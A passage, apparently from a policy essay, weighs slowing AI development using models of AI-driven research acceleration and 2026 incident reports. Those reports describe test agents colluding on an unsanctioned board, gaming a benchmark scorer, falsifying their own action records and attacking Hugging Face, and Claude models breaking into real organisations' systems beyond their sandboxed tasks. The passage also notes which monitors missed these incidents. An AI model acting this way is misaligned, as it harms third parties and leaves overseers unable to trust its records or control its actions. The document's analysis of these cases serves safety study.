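| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for more of it. They would write eight times as much only if coding had become enormously faster, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output. The calculated uplift is nearly 3x in both cases. Strict Amdahl's law doesn't fit the eightfold increase, because researchers who needed code in fixed proportion to other work would never write more than twice as much of it.

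This estimate treats every line of code as equally valuable, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most. When Kwa allows for that, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Kwa doubts that verbose code explains much more than that, because output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and has more than tripled since. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest version of the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

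Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, who co-wrote METR's first trial, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has hardly any value, researchers are producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. The weakest assumption is probably that researchers divide their time well. Kwa concedes that writing code with AI is often fun, so they may do more of it than their research needs.

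Faster researchers still have to wait for chips, so research speeds up less than they do. Kwa uses Greenblatt's rule that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' uplift raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, Kwa's uplift figure of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and Rush's figures make it about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of 3.5.

### When research speeds up research

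These estimates describe a single moment. Whether the speed-up grows depends on how each advance affects the next one, and for that economists use a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *R* is research effort. *A* doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train an equally good model. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when effort increases, and it is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *R*^λ / *A*^β.

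If research effort stayed constant, the growth rate would fall as *A* rose. AI companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. With full automation, doubling software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* would grow in proportion to *A*. The growth rate would then be proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β.

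Suppose that λ is 0.9, β is 0.4 and efficiency takes a year to double. The next doubling takes eight and a half months, and the one after that takes six. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite in less than three and a half years, though real software would reach some limit first. If the two values are swapped, the first three doublings take 12, 17 and 24 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research.

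The outcome in these models depends on the ratio λ/β. Researchers can estimate it from historical data because, when progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The best data in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed improvement. The estimated ratio for Stockfish was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision, the central estimates were above 1, but they were so uncertain that the true values could easily be below 1. For the whole US economy, the ratio is about 0.3.

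Estimates for language models are no more certain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by the number of published papers and got a central estimate above 1 for the ratio. But counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of current models that computer vision researchers developed. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute instead, the figures implied a ratio just below 1. They also doubt that the economic model applies to such a sudden change, because it implies that enough AI researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

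### What happens if compute stays fixed

So far the model has let AI researchers replace everything else, but they would need chips for their experiments too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore made research effort depend on both compute and researchers' work, whether human or AI. They asked what would happen if AI took over the research while the stock of chips stayed the same. The answer again depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between compute and researchers' work:

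- If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, and progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, the researchers' share of the effort weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which cuts their estimates of λ/β by a factor of three and leaves all of them below 1.
- If σ is below 1, effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

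Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies' compute per researcher rose by an even larger factor, which gave a σ of 2.6. But frontier models also grew, and companies may need large experiments to learn about large models. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ came out at about zero. An explosion is possible if σ is 2.6, but nearly ruled out if it is about zero. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right, because they consist of 27 yearly observations and include a guess that research compute was always a third of training compute.

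Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much faster software could improve, at most, with today's chips and an unlimited supply of AI researchers. The table shows this limit if compute and researchers' work carry equal weight.

| σ | Maximum speed, relative to now |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
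| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Estimates of σ for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy mostly imply ceilings between 2 and 100, with a ceiling of about 6 for American manufacturing. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI, because researchers with unlimited help could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the bad ones early. It adds that factory data show the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. More efficient software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

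Forethought's best argument is that software kept improving over the past decade even as the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. Continued improvement under those conditions is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero. Forethought still thinks a shortage of chips could eventually limit progress, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

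Step 4 does not require the explosion this debate is about. A sixfold ceiling on research speed would rule out an explosion, but even a threefold speedup would give safety researchers plenty to worry about. Compute is also not fixed in reality, and Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year. But because ideas keep getting harder to find, that growth mostly sustains the current rate of progress, so a chip shortage would slow research as well as limit any acceleration.

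Better data would help more than better theory. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers random amounts of compute and seeing what they discover. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

### A loop that is not yet self-sustaining

That suggestion comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the most thorough model so far, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues published in September 2026. They examine when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in chips, data or human effort, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee it, since ideas might run out faster than the automated researchers improve.

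In the central loop, better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better software. Each of these three links has an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. (Changes in the capabilities index are measured in points instead, because the index already behaves like a logarithm.) The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and the loop sustains itself if that product is above 1.

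Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate two of the links. Software efficiency and research effort have both about tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency. Scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index imply that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

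There is almost no direct evidence on this last link, so they approximate it. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped programmers. If researchers at Anthropic have become four times as productive since then, as they estimated in March, each point raised their productivity by 9%. At that rate the loop falls short, but by less than the factor of 5 to 10 that Naam estimated.

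The gap between 9% and 15% is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. However, the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and it covers only researchers' work. Kwa's rule for converting that gain into a pace of research lowers the 9% to about 5%. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also contributed to both of the 2025 papers, so the three are not independent checks on each other.

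The loop is probably getting stronger. Early models did nothing for research, and GPT-5 did more for it than GPT-4. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company finds them much more useful than before. In Anthropic's staff polls, the reported speed-up rose from sixfold to twelvefold. Taken at face value, that rise would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than about four and a half points better. But the polls are weak evidence, and they again count only researchers' work.

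### How a weak loop can double the pace

A loop that cannot sustain itself can still speed up progress, so it is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If new chips and human ideas add one point to the index, then at 9% per point, the better model adds enough research effort to produce another 0.6 of a point. That produces a further 0.34, and so on, until the total gain is about 2.4 points. Progress is then about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the loop, but it still depends on new chips and human ideas.

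A loop of strength *x* eventually multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − *x*). If METR is right, Anthropic is improving its models about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.4. If much of the effect has yet to appear, the loop is already stronger than that. The threshold of 1, at which the loop becomes strong enough to sustain itself, matters less than it seems because the speed-up can be large below it. A strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 by ten.

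*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a different model. Burtsev warns against judging the self-improvement loop by the speed of progress, because more money or chips can speed up research without strengthening the loop, and a loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress at first. The time it takes to build a successor also limits how fast progress can accelerate, since improvements only help once they are in a working successor.

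Burtsev adds that companies learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a loop of strength 0.7, too weak to sustain itself, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. The combined strength is then 1.1, which is enough to sustain the loop. Measurements at Anthropic alone could miss this effect, although secrecy at the leading companies presumably limits how much they gain from one another.

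The loop could also be strong for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce "growth spurts". If two processes each use half the compute in a training run and AI cuts the compute needed for one by a factor of ten, the compute needed for the whole run falls by a factor of only 1.8, as in Amdahl's law. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

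The paper also separates the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly get better at optimising code while improving slowly at medicine or management. That might disappoint people who expect AI to transform the economy, but it is not especially reassuring about safety, because breaking into computers depends on narrow capabilities.

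### Lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to build AI, but thinks friction will keep this loop from ever taking off. He expects progress over the next few years to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. He writes that in the last stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the final 1% to 3% of performance.

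Lambert also applies Amdahl's law to the number of agents. A researcher who runs three or four at once gets much more done. Some people can use 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Agents could assign the tasks themselves, but copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ in the growth model. Anthropic's agents repeated one another when they chose their own starting points, but they still easily beat the human researchers.

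Lambert's last source of friction is office politics. He expects people to keep deciding which projects get the chips, though he admits that this is a small effect. Cunningham and colleagues also point to politics outside the companies, where local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, which counts against the strongest reading of Lambert's view. However, he predicted a huge step in 2026, and a single shift to a steeper line would fit his view. A straight line on the capabilities index also already represents exponential growth in effective compute, so his dispute with people who expect exponential progress is partly about the choice of scale.

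A shortage of data might cause more trouble than any of these. Transformer sets out the sceptics' case. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that much of what AI researchers know is unwritten or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. He thinks that even if every employee at a chip factory wore a camera and explained each step, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt to train on them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training models, says that experts are scarce and that rushing the work would only produce "slop".

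Forethought replies in its newsletter that software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, so a software-driven explosion would not need ever more data. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that far more efficient learning is possible. This answers the claim that data must run out, but not Reed's claim about time, because a person or an AI still has to discover how to make AI learn that efficiently. Reed thinks automated researchers will be weakest at finding new approaches of this kind, and the experiments on research judgement so far give his view some support.

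In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from driving. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, mastered chess in four hours. Self-driving cars developed in a similar way but took decades, because safety limits how fast a car can learn on real roads. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will transform the whole economy within months. It is weaker for AI research, which is done mostly on computers, where a failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't injure anyone. Experiments still take time and the largest are expensive, so these limits slow AI research more than chess but less than driving.

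### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters have recently moved their predicted dates earlier. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, gave 8%. Both forecasts predate nearly all the evidence from inside the companies. If the capabilities index tracks effective compute, Anthropic has since gone almost half the way to a tripling, though the industry as a whole has gone much less far.

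In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The estimate appears to rest on the growth in AI's engineering ability, so it depends on whether engineering and persistence are enough without major new ideas. OpenAI's goal of having an AI researcher by March 2028 is mainly evidence of what the company is trying to do.

In November, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that progress is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. The extrapolation relies on METR's tentative finding that no serious bottleneck would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It also applies a trend in well-specified tasks to all of research, including choosing and interpreting experiments,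 where agents have done worst.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has moved his forecast back by a few years and then forward by 11 months, according to Transformer. Changes of that size are reasonable when forecasts depend on numbers such as σ that nobody has managed to measure, but they make any single date a poor basis for planning.

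## Security tests and incidents

Step 5, the claim that safety work cannot keep pace with faster AI progress, is also partly a forecast, but the incidents of 2026 allow a first test of it. Several companies discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and one break-in went undiscovered for seven months. These break-ins are weak evidence for a slowdown if simple precautions would have prevented them.

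### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw could not be used to break in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across other agents doing the same.

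METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and the agents' written reasoning. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. The agents could already produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face to get round this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

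The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, largely to help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, though METR saw only small-scale tests. The agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people, but people depend on the same records to find out what agents have done.

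OpenAI's agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. METR's investigation did not cover the full extent of the damage, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that date. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations, including Hugging Face, of unauthorised activity by its agents.

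Cotra, one of the investigators, described the attack in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a major warning shot that might be the last. McKerchar takes a calmer view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos. He calls the attack more a story about containment than about attackers, and thinks that security practices from the past three decades still determine who gets hacked. He is right that better isolation would probably have stopped the attack. But poor isolation explains only how the agents were able to attack, not why nearly all of the agents on the board joined in.

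### Claude models on the open internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs. It reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

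In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models were also running without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products, as is usual in such tests.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and through one of them reached a security company's database |
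| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abandon its task |

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. According to a list of criticisms in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also wrote to Congress that the incidents resulted mainly from the misconfiguration, but later walked back that claim.

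Anthropic changed its assessment after a longer investigation and now judges the behaviour misaligned. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and gave the model clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic says that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

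The incidents were therefore less alarming than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents organised themselves and experimented with false records. For step 5, though, it is worrying that Anthropic's checks revealed so little. Its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and its researchers could not find a single root cause afterwards. When they tested new monitors on the transcripts, the kind that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the four, but the kind that blocks actions as they happen caught it.

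Newer models also show signs of improvement. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks additional alignment training may be part of the reason. However, the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

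OpenAI's models may not show the same trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### A hardened network for $168

A model can also be dangerous when it does what its user wants. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees skill at attacking computers as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, a company that trains a better coding agent also trains a better attacker, even if it doesn't intend to.

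In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

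Two models had solved AISI's hardened cyber range by 1 December. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about 15 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 43 hours.

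The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and although the network had automatic protection, nobody was watching for intruders or responding to alarms. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though not login credentials. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% on Zero Energy. The result comes from a single network, so it is weak evidence of the success rate on others.

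Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models, acting on their own, could compromise some British company networks. Real networks are often less secure than the simulated one. He also expects models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027, because they are four to six months behind the frontier in this area.

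A second test, described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% at the easy level and 39% at the hard level, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, which Irregular calls "Elite".

The testers had asked for the attacks, so none of this was misalignment. Better alignment would not help much if a criminal obtained such a model without its safeguards. Defenders would need to fix their systems faster, and Haigh advises them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. The failed prediction is also direct evidence for step 5. AISI specialises in measuring these abilities, but a test it expected to stay useful beyond the models of 2026 did not last the year.

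### Safe because the models are not yet capable enough

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In October METR examined that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

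METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This review supports step 5 better than any of the incidents do. If a model is safe because it cannot do much damage, each more capable model is a little less safe unless something else improves, and faster progress reduces that safety sooner. Safeguards could have improved a great deal without yet being the main reason for the low risk, so the review does not show that safety work has stood still. But safeguards will have to become the main reason, and METR had little confidence in the methods for determining when they have.

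OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because tests found a problem before release and a company in a close race accepted the delay. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the news came out. However, this safeguard stops only the faults that the tests detect, and Anthropic's tests had not detected the problem with Mythos 5.

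The security company Gray Swan has since compared how often agents from different developers cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) covers 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. All four companies are under pressure to release models quickly, so lack of time is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Some of them have probably put more effort into the problem or found better methods. The three models with the lowest rates are also among the most capable in the world, so more capable models do not necessarily cheat more.

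Even a low cheating rate matters when companies run many agents. At 0.8%, about 80 of every 10,000 agents would cheat, and a single agent set up the main message board behind the attack on Hugging Face. A model might also behave well in Gray Swan's scenarios but badly in situations that nobody thought to test. A low cheating rate also does not make a model harmless, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least but broke into AISI's network for $168.

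### Would ordinary care have been enough?

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still say that they call for better engineering. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned. One contractor, Irregular, had built the environments for all four, and TechRadar reports that it was also involved in other companies' cases. Checking one contractor's network settings costs far less than slowing down an industry. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks and separated its agents properly. It says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so closer monitoring might have exposed this two months before the attack. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable calls talk of "rogue" agents "a dangerous way of deflecting blame".

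A slowdown would not by itself fix these problems, because a careless company could train models at half the speed and still be careless. There is also no slower-moving frontier company to compare with these ones. The number of incidents may have grown simply because companies now run more agents and search their records more thoroughly.

But ordinary care does not cover every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Setup errors are also hard to eliminate. AISI made one in Zero Energy despite five months of work, help from an American security company and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre. If careful experts make such mistakes, companies running millions of tests will too.

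The pace of AI progress affects security because mistakes can take months to find. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident, and a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks went unnoticed for 11 months, according to ai.rud.is. Suppose a company leaves a test network open to the internet for seven months. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, the models using that network at the end can handle tasks almost four times as long as those at the start. At half that pace, the tasks would be about twice as long. The same mistake therefore exposes the outside world to a much more capable attacker when progress is faster.

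This argument is sound if the time needed to find mistakes stays the same. But agents can search records too, and Anthropic could scan 481 million transcripts only because Claude read the 9.2 million that a first filter had picked out. Better models might therefore find mistakes sooner, though current models are not dependable enough to replace people. METR's investigators at OpenAI also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

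Finding out why a model misbehaved takes longer than noticing that it did. METR has said that fully investigating an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Its agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. At the current rate, the length of the tasks that the best models can finish grows by about 40% in eight weeks, so by the time METR reports, Anthropic may already be testing a model that METR has not studied.

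## What a delay would gain and what it would cost

Slower progress would let METR finish an investigation before the next model arrives. Safety researchers might also use the extra time to find ways to prevent a disaster, but people would go on dying of diseases that the postponed models might have helped to cure. Step 6 is the claim that the reduction in risk would outweigh the harm caused by the delay.

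### What people would do with the time

Companies that slow down too much can speed up again, but people who lose control of an AI system that can copy itself and resist being shut down may never regain it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* starts from the premise that in some realistic scenarios, humanity dies or loses power over its future unless alignment researchers get more time. It asks people who find such scenarios far-fetched what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. The question is useful because some objections to a slowdown are really doubts about the danger.

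Extra time helps only if researchers can use it, and Amodei thinks they could not have in 2023. Models then could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can reproduce and investigate, as Anthropic did when it restarted the Mythos 5 attack from various points. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time to run the companies' operations more carefully, test models for longer, and work on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

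Gaining the year or two Amodei hopes for would take a sharp slowdown. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. At half the current pace, models would become that capable in 12 to 24 months, a gain of only six months to a year. To gain one to two years, companies would have to slow to about a third of the current pace.

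Governments also need time, because they move more slowly than AI does. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. In four years, models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and many countries need about that long to pass and enforce one major law. Even if safety researchers discovered nothing during a delay, it would give legislators time to pass laws and companies time to patch their software.

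In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if hardly anyone tries to prevent it, and at 7% if countries cooperate closely and spend ten years on safety. Spread evenly over the ten years, the difference is almost seven percentage points a year. But the plans also differ in money and political will, so the extra time explains only part of the difference, and the estimates are one researcher's judgement.

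### Why some critics want to stop altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think pacing AI research is not nearly enough. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. *The Problem*, published by their institute, MIRI, makes the same case and describes human extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt development. Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want a permanent ban. They have suggested that genetically enhanced humans might one day be clever enough to build superintelligence safely, though that would take decades.

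Others reach a similar conclusion but are less certain of doom. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so it is not a throw of "cosmic dice". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland agrees that choices matter but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also doubts that well-run companies and moderate caution would be enough.

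The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 doesn't help much if the driver can't see the edge. Häggström (2026) changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, after Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Over six generations of models, these waits would add up to 12 weeks.

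The comparison with fog assumes that developing AI more slowly would reveal nothing about the dangers ahead. Amodei's case assumes the opposite, that researchers can learn from the faults of today's models how to prevent those of later ones. There is some evidence for this when the later models are only modestly larger, since the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Nobody knows whether such methods would work on a superintelligence. If they would not, an extra year or two of studying current models would do little good, and Yudkowsky and Soares would be right that pacing does not address the real problem.

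### What patients and workers would lose

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he feels the harm of delay personally. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, postponing the necessary models by a year could lead to tens of millions more deaths.

The loss from a delay would be smaller if something other than AI limits medical progress. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, and then factories and health services have to get it to patients. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, getting a better model a year late would delay very few cures. But patients would wait the full year for a cure that depends on a discovery only the better model could produce. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown.

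Similar limits apply to the economy. The economist Charles Jones, whose model of innovation underlies much of the debate about step 4, calls the slow parts of a process "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his view that AI will keep improving rapidly but add only modestly to growth in the medium term. In simulations by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, explosive growth begins only after about 75 years, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. These results weaken the case for hurrying, but they also suggest that society has more time to prepare than advocates of a slowdown think.

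Opponents of a slowdown also argue that the feared acceleration may never come, and Fist and Khan accept that shortages of compute or data could keep AI improving at no more than its current rate. In that case, a limit on acceleration would do very little harm. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most opponents of pacing expect progress that is fast by historical standards but far slower than what supporters of pacing want to prevent. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car. The argument that a limit would do little harm holds only if the limit takes effect when progress accelerates. A rule that cut today's pace to a third would have drawbacks whether or not an acceleration was coming.

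### A break-even calculation

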